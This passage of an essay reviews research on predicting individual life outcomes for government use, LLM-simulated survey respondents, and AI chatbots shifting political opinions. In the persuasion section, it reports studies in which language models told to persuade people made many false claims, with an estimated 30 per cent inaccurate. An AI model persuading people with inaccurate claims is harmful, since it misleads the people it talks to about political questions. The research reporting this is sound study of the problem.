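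The Dutch challenge, PreFer, was a stricter test. Its 147 participants had to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. They could use a survey that asked about health, values and plans for children, and some could also use official registers of jobs, incomes, homes and relatives. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The F1 score in the table combines the two percentages above it, and a perfect score is 1.

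| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes | about 6 million | 1,382 |
| Share of new parents that the best model found | 64% | 66% |
| Share of its predicted new parents who had a child | 55% | 91% |
| F1 of the best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| F1 of a simple model | 0.19 (age, sex, partner, children, education) | 0.64 (stated plans for children) |

Births were more common in the survey's sample, which raised its score, but it stayed slightly ahead after the organisers corrected for this. It also did better when both models made predictions for the same people. Much of its advantage came from asking people whether and when they planned to have a child. Most of the survey models did no better than those answers alone. A couple's plans are the kind of knowledge Hayek had in mind, and millions of tax and housing records were a poor substitute for them.

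More records would probably not have closed the gap. The register model barely improved when it was trained on more than about 100,000 people. More complex methods did not help either. A version of life2vec and a language model trained on written life histories both scored 0.57, slightly below the winner, which used decision trees. The five best register models all missed the same 21 per cent of new parents.

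PreFer closed in October 2024, and models have improved since. In *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, Satish, Hafner and colleagues (2026) turned the records of 6 million Dutch residents into short written biographies and trained a language model on them. The model predicted births better than a simple demographic model, and improved when the biographies included a prediction from decision trees.

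*LifeSentence* (2026) reports a more striking result on a different task. Its model takes a person's history up to a random point and predicts the next recorded event and the person's age when it happens. It gets both right 35.3 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as the next-best model. This is progress, but the task is easier than predicting when a child is 9 how they will be doing at 15, because the next event is often soon and sometimes follows a timetable, as finishing school does.

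There is little evidence about how newer models do on that kind of question. Cantrell and colleagues used only standard methods. *Flattening Sociological Reasoning in LLMs in Life Outcome Inference* tested how well three reasoning models from 2025 could predict how much education young people from the Fragile Families study would have by age 22. The paper reports that the models tended towards the most common answers and underestimated how many people end up in a very different position from their parents.

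### Where the remaining error comes from

After the Challenge, some of its organisers interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose child had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) used these interviews to work out what the models had missed in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They divide the prediction error into two parts.

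Suppose two children have identical records, but one gets an average grade of 2 and the other a 4. A model has to give both the same prediction. The best prediction is 3, which leaves a squared error of 1 for each child. Lundberg and colleagues call this irreducible error. If the model predicts 2.5 instead because it has learned the pattern badly, the average squared error rises to 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is learning error.

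The interviews suggest why children with similar records have such different outcomes. The model predicted an average grade of 3.06 for a girl the researchers call Bella, but she got 1.50. Her father died and her mother became depressed after the last survey the model could use. A boy called Charles did badly in the one term that counted because he attended online school from the basement, where he played video games. Other causes were already present at age 9, but no one had asked about them. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school when her mother was struggling.

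Adding questions about neighbours would reduce the irreducible error but could raise the learning error. With 12,942 yes-or-no questions, there are far more possible sets of answers than people who have ever lived, so a model has almost no examples of any exact combination to learn from. Adding more families helps with this, but their data still wouldn't include events that happen after it is collected, such as a death.

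*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, a 2024 reply, objects to the word "irreducible", pointing out that the limit depends on what information is available and so may shift as data improve. A government with up-to-date registers would learn of the death of Bella's father within days, but it would then be responding to an event rather than predicting one. In Deutsch's terms, better records would have reduced the lag without adding much lead. A faster response might still have been enough for Bella, if somebody had used the information to help her.

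Some of the error comes from luck. When the Challenge results came out, Sara McLanahan, who had helped to run the study since the 1990s, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables. PreFer suggests that both are true. Its organisers simulated a population in which a model was given everybody's age, relationship and firm plans, and only conception, pregnancy and contraception involved chance. Even then, the best possible F1 score on the register task was between 0.88 and 0.96. The actual score was only 0.59, so luck in having children explains only part of the error. Luck in finding a partner or losing a job presumably explains more.

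### One person or ten thousand

Many government decisions depend only on averages or totals, which can be quite predictable even when individual lives are not. A pension fund needs to know how long its members will live on average, and a city needs to know how many school places to provide.

Breen and Seltzer, in *Can we really predict individual-level longevity*, studied 121,000 American men born in 1910. From age 65, those with a college education lived nearly three years longer than those with only elementary schooling, which is a large difference for a pension fund or a health ministry. But the best model based on the men's circumstances at about age 30 explained only 1.3 per cent of the variation in their age at death, because within every group some men died in their sixties and others lived past 95.

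A city can use the same principle. If each of 10,000 families has a 6 per cent chance of eviction, the city should expect about 600 evictions. If the evictions are independent of one another, the actual number will usually be within 50 of that, and the city can budget for emergency housing without knowing which families will need it.

The calculation fails if something affects all the families at once, because a shared shock doesn't average out over a large population the way individual bad luck does. In a recession, everyone's risk might double, and the city would face 1,200 evictions. Governments therefore have good reason to worry about anything that could change the average risk, including their own policies.

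### Knowing who is at risk and knowing what helps

A government that could predict perfectly which children would fail at school would still have to find out how to help them. The mother's marital status at the child's birth was one of the four variables in the Challenge's simple model, but it doesn't follow that persuading parents to marry would raise their children's grades. Married parents may differ from unmarried ones in income, health or how well they get on, and marrying wouldn't change most of these differences.

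Even help that works may do little for the people at greatest risk. Suppose an office can afford to help only one of two groups of 100 families. In the first group, 40 per cent will lose their homes, and help lowers this only to 38 per cent because their debts are too large. In the second, 20 per cent will lose their homes, and help lowers this to 10 per cent. If the office ranks families by risk, it helps the first group and prevents two evictions, although helping the second would have prevented ten.

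Wisconsin has used a system of this kind for years to identify pupils at risk of dropping out of school. In a study cited in the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), Perdomo, Britton, Hardt and Abebe found that the system ranked pupils accurately but had little if any effect on graduation. They also argued that schools could direct help just as well based on pupils' schools and districts, without a score for each child.

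Prediction is more useful when the action is fixed and its effect is well understood. A judge deciding on bail mainly needs to know whether the defendant would flee or commit a crime if released. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing judges with a model in these decisions could cut the number of people in jail before trial by 40 per cent with no increase in crime. The model can be far from perfect and still predict better than judges, who also have to guess. However, the estimate comes from past cases, and defendants, lawyers and police might behave differently if a court adopted the model.

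### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour once they learn a policy is now known as the Lucas critique. Inflation and unemployment are the standard example. Here is a simple version with invented numbers:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − the inflation people expected)

Suppose people have always expected inflation of 2 per cent. In years when it reached 4 per cent, wages lagged behind prices, firms hired more workers, and unemployment fell from 5 to 4 per cent. Decades of data would show this pattern clearly, and a government might respond by keeping inflation at 4 per cent permanently. Unemployment falls in the first year, but then workers expect 4 per cent inflation and ask for higher wages. Unemployment goes back to 5 per cent, and inflation stays at 4 per cent.

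The data were accurate, and ten times as much data would only have given a more precise estimate of the old pattern. Lucas wanted economists to model what people want and how they form expectations, so they could predict how people would respond to an untried policy. That requires a theory of behaviour that still holds under the new policy, which a record of past behaviour can't guarantee. A government can also try the policy in a few places first and see how people respond, although they may behave differently once it is permanent.

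### Predictions that change the outcome

In Lucas's argument, people change their behaviour because they come to expect the policy. Performative prediction can happen even if the people concerned have never heard of the prediction, for example when an office uses it to decide whom to help. Computer scientists have studied this formally since 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues defined it mathematically.

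In a hypothetical example, 1,000 families are behind with their rent. Without help, 40 per cent would lose their homes, and help from the housing office halves that risk. The office helps families whose risk its model estimates at above 25 per cent, and it retrains the model every year on the previous year's results. New families with the same problem arrive each year.

| Year | Predicted risk | What the office does | Evictions |
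|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Helps all 1,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | Helps nobody | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | Helps all 1,000 | 200 |
| 4 | 20% | Helps nobody | 400 |

The help worked in year 1, so the next model rated the same kind of family as low risk and the office withdrew the help. Each year the model fits the previous year's data perfectly but predicts the current year incorrectly. The swings would be the same with data on a million families as with data on a thousand.

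*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) explains that Perdomo and colleagues were interested in predictions that remain correct after people act on them, a property called performative stability. The housing office cannot make such a prediction, because any figure above 25 per cent leads to a rate of 20 per cent, and any lower figure leads to 40 per cent.

It could get one by adjusting the amount of help gradually. Suppose it helps everybody when the predicted risk is 40 per cent, half the families when it is 20 per cent, and so on in proportion. If the prediction is 26.7 per cent, it helps two-thirds of the families, and 26.7 per cent of all the families lose their homes. The model is now exactly right every year, but that doesn't make the policy good, because 267 families are evicted and helping everyone would have kept the number at 200.

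Accuracy is harder to judge when predictions affect outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that the risks a model predicts can match the outcomes it helps to produce even when its prediction error is as large as possible. For example, if a forecast of no bank failures keeps depositors calm, no bank fails. If a forecast of a 50 per cent risk starts a panic in which half the banks fail, that forecast is also right, but it doesn't show which banks will survive.

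The housing office could avoid the swings by recording who received help and predicting what would happen without it. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats using a model as an intervention with its own effect on the outcome, which suits this problem. But if the office helps every flagged family, it will soon have no recent cases of families who went without help. When it can't afford to help them all, it could choose by lottery. If 100 of the 500 families it helped lost their homes, compared with 200 of the 500 it didn't help, it could estimate that the risk without help was 40% and that help reduced it by 20 percentage points. Withholding help that the office could afford, just to learn this, would be much harder to defend.

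A prediction can also make itself come true. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* cites research on a formula for pricing stock options that became more accurate as traders began to use it. The paper argues that institutions should expect such effects wherever they use machine learning, and keep correcting for them instead of looking for a stable point. This seems sensible where the people affected can show that a prediction was wrong, but sometimes they can't. If landlords reject a family because of its risk score, the family may end up homeless, and the records will appear to confirm the score. The same can happen with benefit claimants' risk scores if an office counts its own demands for repayment as evidence of fraud.

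## Simulated publics built from language models

Officials often want to know how people would react to something new, such as a tax or a bus timetable, but records show only what people have already done. Simulmatics tried to predict such reactions using 480 voter types and old polls. Its closest successors use language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text what people tend to write. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) traces the history from Pool's election simulation to these models.

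A simulated respondent is a language model prompted or trained to answer as a given person or type of person would. Researchers often call a group of them a silicon sample, and call one that imitates a particular real person a digital twin.

### Three ways to build a respondent

The cheapest method is a demographic prompt. The researcher tells the model to answer as, for example, a 34-year-old Protestant woman on a low income in rural Ohio, and adds a survey question. Repeating this with thousands of descriptions gives a complete survey. Simulmatics depended on questions pollsters had already asked, while a language model will answer almost any question, including ones it has no good basis for answering.

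An interview gives the model far more information about a person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into the prompt and told the model to imitate that person. Long questionnaires can serve the same purpose. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, published the answers of over 2,000 people to more than 500 questions so that anyone could build digital twins of the respondents.

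Researchers can also train the model further on records of how people have answered or behaved. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, instead used more than 12 million published group-level statistics from about 40 countries. This avoids collecting anybody's life story, which European privacy law makes difficult. Imam founded the company that sells the resulting system.

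### What the 85 per cent measures

In the best-known result in this field, Park and colleagues' simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as the people they simulated at reproducing those people's survey answers. The participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, then answered them again two weeks later and gave the same answer 81 per cent of the time. The simulations matched the first answers 69 per cent of the time, which is about 85 per cent of 81. They therefore got nearly a third of the answers wrong, although nobody could expect them to predict answers that people change within two weeks.

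Random guessing would have scored about 0.33 on this scale, and a prompt with only age, sex, race and political ideology scored 0.71. The interview closed about half the gap between that score and people's own consistency.

Park and colleagues have since repeated the tests with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. With the interview alone, it matches 69.4 per cent of answers, hardly more than the older model did. Adding each person's survey answers raises this to 72.8 per cent, and a smaller model they trained on the participants' own responses reaches 75.2 per cent. The participants themselves now score 79.5 per cent, so the two rounds are only roughly comparable. Even so, better information about each person seems to have improved the match more than the newer model did.

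The simulations were much worse at predicting what people did with money. In five economic games with real payments, none of the prompted simulations predicted a person's choices better than guessing the average for everyone, and giving them interviews or surveys didn't help. This is a serious limitation for a government, which usually cares more about what people will do than what they would tell an interviewer.

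### Much weaker results for individuals

Toubia's group at Columbia University ran a harder test. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article, and asked each person's twin the same questions. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 was off by one point out of a possible six, so its accuracy was 0.83.

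| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Answering at random scores 0.629, so the 0.748 is less impressive than it looks. Compared with the 14 demographic facts alone, the 500 answers barely improved accuracy and raised the correlation only to 0.20. Squaring this gives 0.04, about what the best Fragile Families models scored when predicting eviction or job loss.

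The twins were not very good at predicting averages either. Their average answer to a question differed from the real average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about the error you would get from asking ten real people. The group also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the older GPT-4.1 gave the best overall results.

### Predicting the results of experiments

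Language models have done better at predicting which of several messages will have the largest effect. For their *Nature* paper *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In a typical experiment, some people read a message and others don't, and the effect is the difference between their answers. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans under each condition, then compared the simulated differences with the real ones.

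An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual results, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation stayed high for studies that were unpublished when the model's training data ended, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. In 15 much larger studies, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

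The model was worse at predicting the size of the effects. In an independent comment on the *Nature* paper, Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4's estimates were about twice the real effects. Suppose three leaflets raise vaccination by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, and the model predicts 2, 4 and 8. The predictions correlate perfectly with the real effects, so a health ministry would pick the right leaflet. But if the campaign is worth its cost only when it raises vaccination by more than 5 points, the ministry would run a campaign it should have dropped.

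Models are also worse at predicting effects that differ between groups. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions. An interaction might be a reminder letter working on young people but not on old ones, and officials often need to know about such differences. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) correctly predicted the outcomes of 78 per cent of 276 experiments in real settings, but had difficulty with those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas.

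### How all of these can be true

Much of the disagreement comes from different ways of scoring. In this invented example, three people answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 7, and a model given no information about them produces the same set of answers for each person.

| | Trust in doctors | Worry about crime | Support for algorithms in hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 7 | 4 | 1 |
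| Carla | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Model, for all three | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The model's accuracy is 0.93 on Peng and colleagues' measure. Each person's three answers correlate perfectly with the model's, because everyone trusts doctors most and likes hiring algorithms least. But the model's answers don't show who trusts doctors more than others do, so the correlation across people is zero. Park and colleagues (2024) calculated correlations across questions, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across people, which is one reason their figures differ so much.

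The questions also differed. Interviews about someone's life contain a lot of information about standard survey topics. Park and colleagues found that the transcripts stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten more. Peng and colleagues included topics that the twins' source answers did not cover. Predicting an experiment is a different task, because the model needs only the average reaction to each message and doesn't have to distinguish between individuals.

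The same model can therefore help a city choose between two leaflets and be nearly useless for deciding which residents need a visit. Neither result shows that the model could predict the effect of a large policy. The title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) states the objection. A simulated population can resemble the real one in every published table and still respond wrongly when something changes, for much the same reason as the models Lucas criticised.

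### Too little variation

Real people disagree more than their simulations do. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' answers varied less than the people's in 154 of 164 outcomes. A language model leans strongly towards the typical answer, and details about a person shift its prediction only part of the way towards that person's own answer. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, 2026) found the same fault in ordinary statistical models of a Taiwanese election survey. Any method designed to minimise its errors tends to stay close to the average. Ku's language models were 67 per cent accurate on partisan attitudes but only 23 per cent accurate on Taiwan's sovereignty.

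The newer version of the Park study measures how far richer information reduces such distortions. All of these figures come from Claude Opus 5.5:

| | Demographic prompt | Interview and survey answers | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to real people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

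When a model is given a demographic prompt, the conservatives it simulates hold conservative views on nearly everything, while real conservatives are much less consistent. Using the interview and survey answers removed about half of each distortion but did not reduce the tendency to play the economic games too rationally. A newer model does not necessarily simulate people better, since the older GPT-4o showed little loss of variation with the same kind of demographic prompt.

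A simulated survey can have the right share of people giving each answer even when no simulated person resembles a real one. For example, it might include the right share of churchgoers and the right share of people who support legal abortion, but no churchgoers who support it. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) tests for this by comparing each real person's answers to 100 questions with those of the most similar simulated person. A score of 1 means the simulated group covers real people as well as another group of real people would, and higher scores are worse.

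On the World Values Survey, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 (lower is better). A crude method that picks each answer independently at random, in the right proportions, scored 1.16. A standard statistical model that captures how pairs of answers go together scored 1.04. Larger models and more reasoning narrowed the gap, but no version of the language models beat that statistical model. The comparison is somewhat unfair because both statistical methods had access to the real answers and the language models did not. A government that already has a good survey may still be better off with the statistical model.

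### Minorities, wording and stereotypes

Errors are larger for some groups than for others. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), written for the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, reports that surveys of digital twins estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In Singapore, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found higher accuracy for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much lower accuracy for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44.

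Results for the same group can conflict. Bickley notes that GPT-4 predicted the results of experiments slightly better for white and Republican samples. An official can't assume that a model that worked for a group in one study will work for that group in another.

Richer information has reduced some of these gaps. In the newer Park study, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups fell from 7.9 percentage points with a demographic prompt to 5.2 with the interview and survey answers. The remaining gap equals the difference in how consistently the groups answered when asked twice. The gap by education fell from 6.9 points to 2.7. But the interview alone widened the gap by race, although the 2024 paper had reported that interviews narrowed it.

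Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulations can also exaggerate how much groups differ and tend to make some answers nearly universal. Both could happen if the model gives every simulated person the most likely answer for their group. If 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another support a policy, simulated support would be 100 per cent and zero. Asking the model for probabilities instead of a single answer would avoid this particular error.

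Results also depend on how the researcher asks the question. Kumagae and Kaneko varied the wording of their prompts and shuffled the answer options, because models can favour an option for its label or position. Bisbee and colleagues found that the same prompt gave different results over three months, presumably because the company had changed the model. Such changes can make it impossible to check an old result, and a public body that relies on a commercial model may not know when it has changed.

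### An election after the training data ended

Many tests use surveys and elections that a model may have read about in training. Argyle and colleagues' simulated votes matched those of real Americans about 90 per cent of the time, but the real votes were from 2012 to 2020, and most votes can be predicted from party alone. The American midterm elections of November 2026 allowed a fairer test. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes forecasts that the polling firm finalised for 14 Senate races five weeks before the vote.

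Verasight's method resembled Pool's. The company divided the electorate into 21 million combinations of place and personal characteristics. It then drew 1,000 personas for each state and had GPT-6, a leading OpenAI model, estimate how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate.

| | Simulated voters | Polling averages on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the winning margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
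| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners named correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it had an interest in this result. The gap was also smaller than the headline suggests. Subtracting each method's average lean leaves typical errors of about 6.0 and 5.1 points, and 14 races in a single election are too few to show which method is better. But a simulated poll is supposed to save money by replacing real ones, and this one was less accurate even though Verasight had adjusted the simulated electorate using recent party-support figures from real surveys.

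Verasight had also adjusted the simulation to match the 2024 results, much as Simulmatics had started from the 1956 results. This may explain part of the Republican lean, though the polls leaned the same way. The simulation did worst among young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. These groups resemble the voters Abelson worried about in 1978.

### Simulating whole populations

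Some researchers want simulated people to talk to each other, since opinions and panics spread through contact. In *Generative Agents* (2023), an early and much-copied example, characters in a simulated town called Smallville remembered events, made plans and spread news. In the paper's test, 100 people compared the characters' answers in interviews and judged how believable they were. This is a reasonable test for a video game, but believable characters may still behave differently from real people.

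Later simulations are far larger. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) cites one that tested a universal basic income on more than 10,000 agents, and others on vaccine hesitancy and diplomacy. *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026), an overview from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes MatrAIx, a project started by Harvard and MIT that has created 8.3 billion personas, about one for every living person. It also reports that agents in a simulation called Emergence World fell in love, married and suspected that they were living in a simulation. This behavior isn't good evidence that the simulation is realistic, because language models learn from text with many stories about love, marriage and simulated worlds.

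Interviewing more people reduces a poll's margin of error, from about 3 percentage points with 1,000 people to about 0.1 with a million. Adding simulated people reduces sampling error in the same way, but they all come from the same model and share its faults. If Verasight had used a million personas per state, its forecasts would still have leaned towards the Republicans by nearly 6 points.

Interaction between agents adds another source of error. If each agent is slightly too willing to believe a rumour, the result of a survey would shift a little, but in a network each agent passes the rumour to others, and the error can grow at every step. To check such a model, researchers would need to compare it with real records of who talked to whom and what happened next, which an opinion survey can't provide.

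Imam's simulation of a planned metro closure shows both the promise and the difficulty of simulating a public with a language model. Its 1,425 riders represent about 28,300 residents who face longer journeys when buses replace trains. A conventional planning formula predicts that 9.3 per cent will change their behaviour, for example by driving. When Imam gives the language model this formula as a starting point, it predicts 11.8 per cent, with people under 40 changing more than older people. Without the formula, the model predicts that 45 per cent will change, and the length of the delay hardly affects its answers.

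The prediction therefore depends mostly on the conventional formula. The simulation also leaves out how people's choices affect one another, so riders who switch to cars add no traffic. It does offer at least a limited test, which few large simulations do. The closure has not happened yet, and Imam has already published a digital fingerprint of the prediction and the rule for scoring it, so nobody can quietly change them later.

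### Companies, campaigns and governments

Investors have funded these simulations without waiting for better validation. Simile, a company based on the Park study, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, reports that its customers include the consultancy Deloitte and the American pharmacy chain CVS, which used 400,000 AI twins to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile claims an accuracy of 85 to 99 per cent, but these are its own figures.

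The Park result may not apply to those 400,000 twins, because it depends on rich information about each person. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and first round of tests, so paying 400,000 people at that rate would cost $24 million. Forgetting to take pills is also a matter of behaviour rather than opinion, and the simulations in the Park study were weakest on behaviour.

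Aaru, a rival valued at nearly $1 billion, builds simulated populations from public and licensed data instead of interviews. Huxiu reports that it reproduced a complex survey by the consultancy EY in one day, with results very close to the original. Aaru also got its forecast of the 2024 American presidential election wrong. Matching an existing survey is easier than forecasting an election, and it doesn't show that the method can replace a new survey.

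Political campaigns are an obvious market for simulated publics, as they were for Simulmatics. In an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab discusses research on when parties can use simulated focus groups. A party that tests a slogan this way risks mainly its own money and votes, but a ministry that tests a benefit rule imposes the risk on people who cannot opt out.

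There is more evidence that governments could soon buy such "social digital twins" than that they already use them to make decisions. *Conditional Endorsement* used an international survey of adult skills to describe simulated adults with different skill levels, and had them assess Canada's national AI strategy. Both this study and the basic income simulation are research exercises. Imam calls the metro study preliminary and does not report that any transport authority acted on it.

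### Asking a model instead of citizens

Officials could still use a low-cost simulation to improve public consultation, for example by finding confusing questions in a questionnaire before sending it out, or by listing objections they had missed. The *Nature* study found that combining the model's forecasts with human ones gave better results than either alone, which also suggests using models alongside people.

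Simulating a public becomes a problem when it replaces consultation. If a council plans to move a bus stop, a resident may object that patients use it to reach a dialysis clinic. A language model could produce a similar objection and perhaps a hundred equally plausible ones, but only someone who knows the area can tell the council which are true.

Officials might also get answers that suit them. Peng and colleagues' twins gave answers that were more accepting of algorithms in hiring than those of the real people, and described online targeting as less of an intrusion on their privacy. A government that used a similar model to predict whether citizens would accept automated decisions might therefore overestimate their acceptance. The twins also gave near-perfect answers on matters that confused real people, so a benefits office that tested a complicated letter on them could conclude that everyone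 would understand it.

Even if the model has no built-in bias, an official can keep rewording the question until the answer is convenient. People also do this with real polls, but each one costs money and involves an outside firm. With a simulation, one person could try fifty versions in an afternoon and report only the last. An outside reviewer would need all fifty prompts and results, the model version, and a sample of real answers for comparison.

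People who take part in a real consultation can refuse to answer, complain about the question or organise against the plan. The Chileans who stopped Project Camelot objected to the study itself, which they couldn't have expressed by answering its questions. Simulated citizens can't take a ministry to court or vote it out, and the people they stand for may never learn that anyone consulted a model on their behalf. If officials then tell the public that "citizens support the plan", no particular person is in a position to deny it.

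Replacing surveys would also weaken the simulations, because models need new answers from real people to stay accurate. In one of Imam's tests, on surveys newer than the underlying language model, the specially trained model did worse than a simple assumption that each group's difference from the national average hadn't changed since the last survey. That method works only while somebody keeps running the survey. A government that cancelled it to save money would have an increasingly outdated picture of its citizens and no independent figures to check it against.

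## Changing political opinions with AI conversation

A forecast has no effect until someone acts on it, and campaigns usually act by sending messages. Simulmatics could not send them, and direct mail takes weeks to bring a response. A chatbot gets a reply within a minute and can adapt its next argument to the person's objection. Conversation is therefore a much faster feedback loop than direct mail, and a language model can hold many conversations at once.

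### Cambridge Analytica's claims

Cambridge Analytica was a British-run consultancy that worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump in the 2016 American election. It claimed to have a powerful way to influence people by predicting their personalities from data and showing them advertisements to match. Its most notorious data came from a Facebook quiz app built by Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data about their Facebook friends, up to 87 million people in all. Kogan's company gave Cambridge Analytica data or personality scores for about 30 million American voters.

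Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), seized the firm's computers and reported its findings in a letter to Parliament. The ICO (2020) found that the firm mostly used standard methods from free software libraries. The firm had advertised over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the regulator thought was probably an exaggeration. The firm's models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the firm's staff doubted their bosses' public claims.

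The letter doesn't prove that the advertisements failed, because the ICO investigated how data was used and did not measure votes. The ICO also could not establish which of Kogan's data the campaigns had used. A former member of the parliamentary committee complained in Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) that the letter was too narrow. Later experiments are better evidence about whether tailored messages persuade people. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that messages an AI tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

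Facebook had the best chance to stop the data collection. In May 2014 it refused Kogan's request for longer access because the request broke its rules, but it let his app keep running through a grace period, and he kept collecting data. The ICO opened its investigation in 2017, after the election.

### What one conversation does

Two large studies of AI persuasion came out in December 2025. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again.

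On a scale of agreement, participants ended up an average of 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group. This doesn't mean that 9.4 per cent of people changed sides, since somebody who moves from 30 to 39 still disagrees. A month after talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, people still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect.

The experiments also compared ways of making a model more persuasive:

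| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (small and large open models) | 2.3 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |

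Personal data, which Cambridge Analytica had sold as its great advantage, added the least to a model's persuasiveness. Post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from its main body of text, mattered much more, as did the number of factual claims. Models that made the most factual claims were generally the most persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

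However, more persuasive models also made more false claims. Under other instructions, 78 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, but only 62 per cent were when it was told to rely on information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive options they tested would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models that have to produce 20 facts in a few minutes probably make false claims because they run out of accurate ones.

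People's choice of candidate was harder to change. In the *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of this remained a month later. It puts the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at under one point. The effect was above 10 points in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject most voters had probably thought about much less than they had about Trump.

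### Experts, petitions and newer models

Many of these comparisons set AI against a control group or an advertisement, and a skilled human might have done just as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Although the debaters chose the issues, had eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000, AI shifted people's opinions 4.6 points further than they did.

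Speed explains most of this advantage. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced about 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since received extra coaching. Arguing by text also favored the AI, since a doorstep canvasser can talk much faster than anyone can type.

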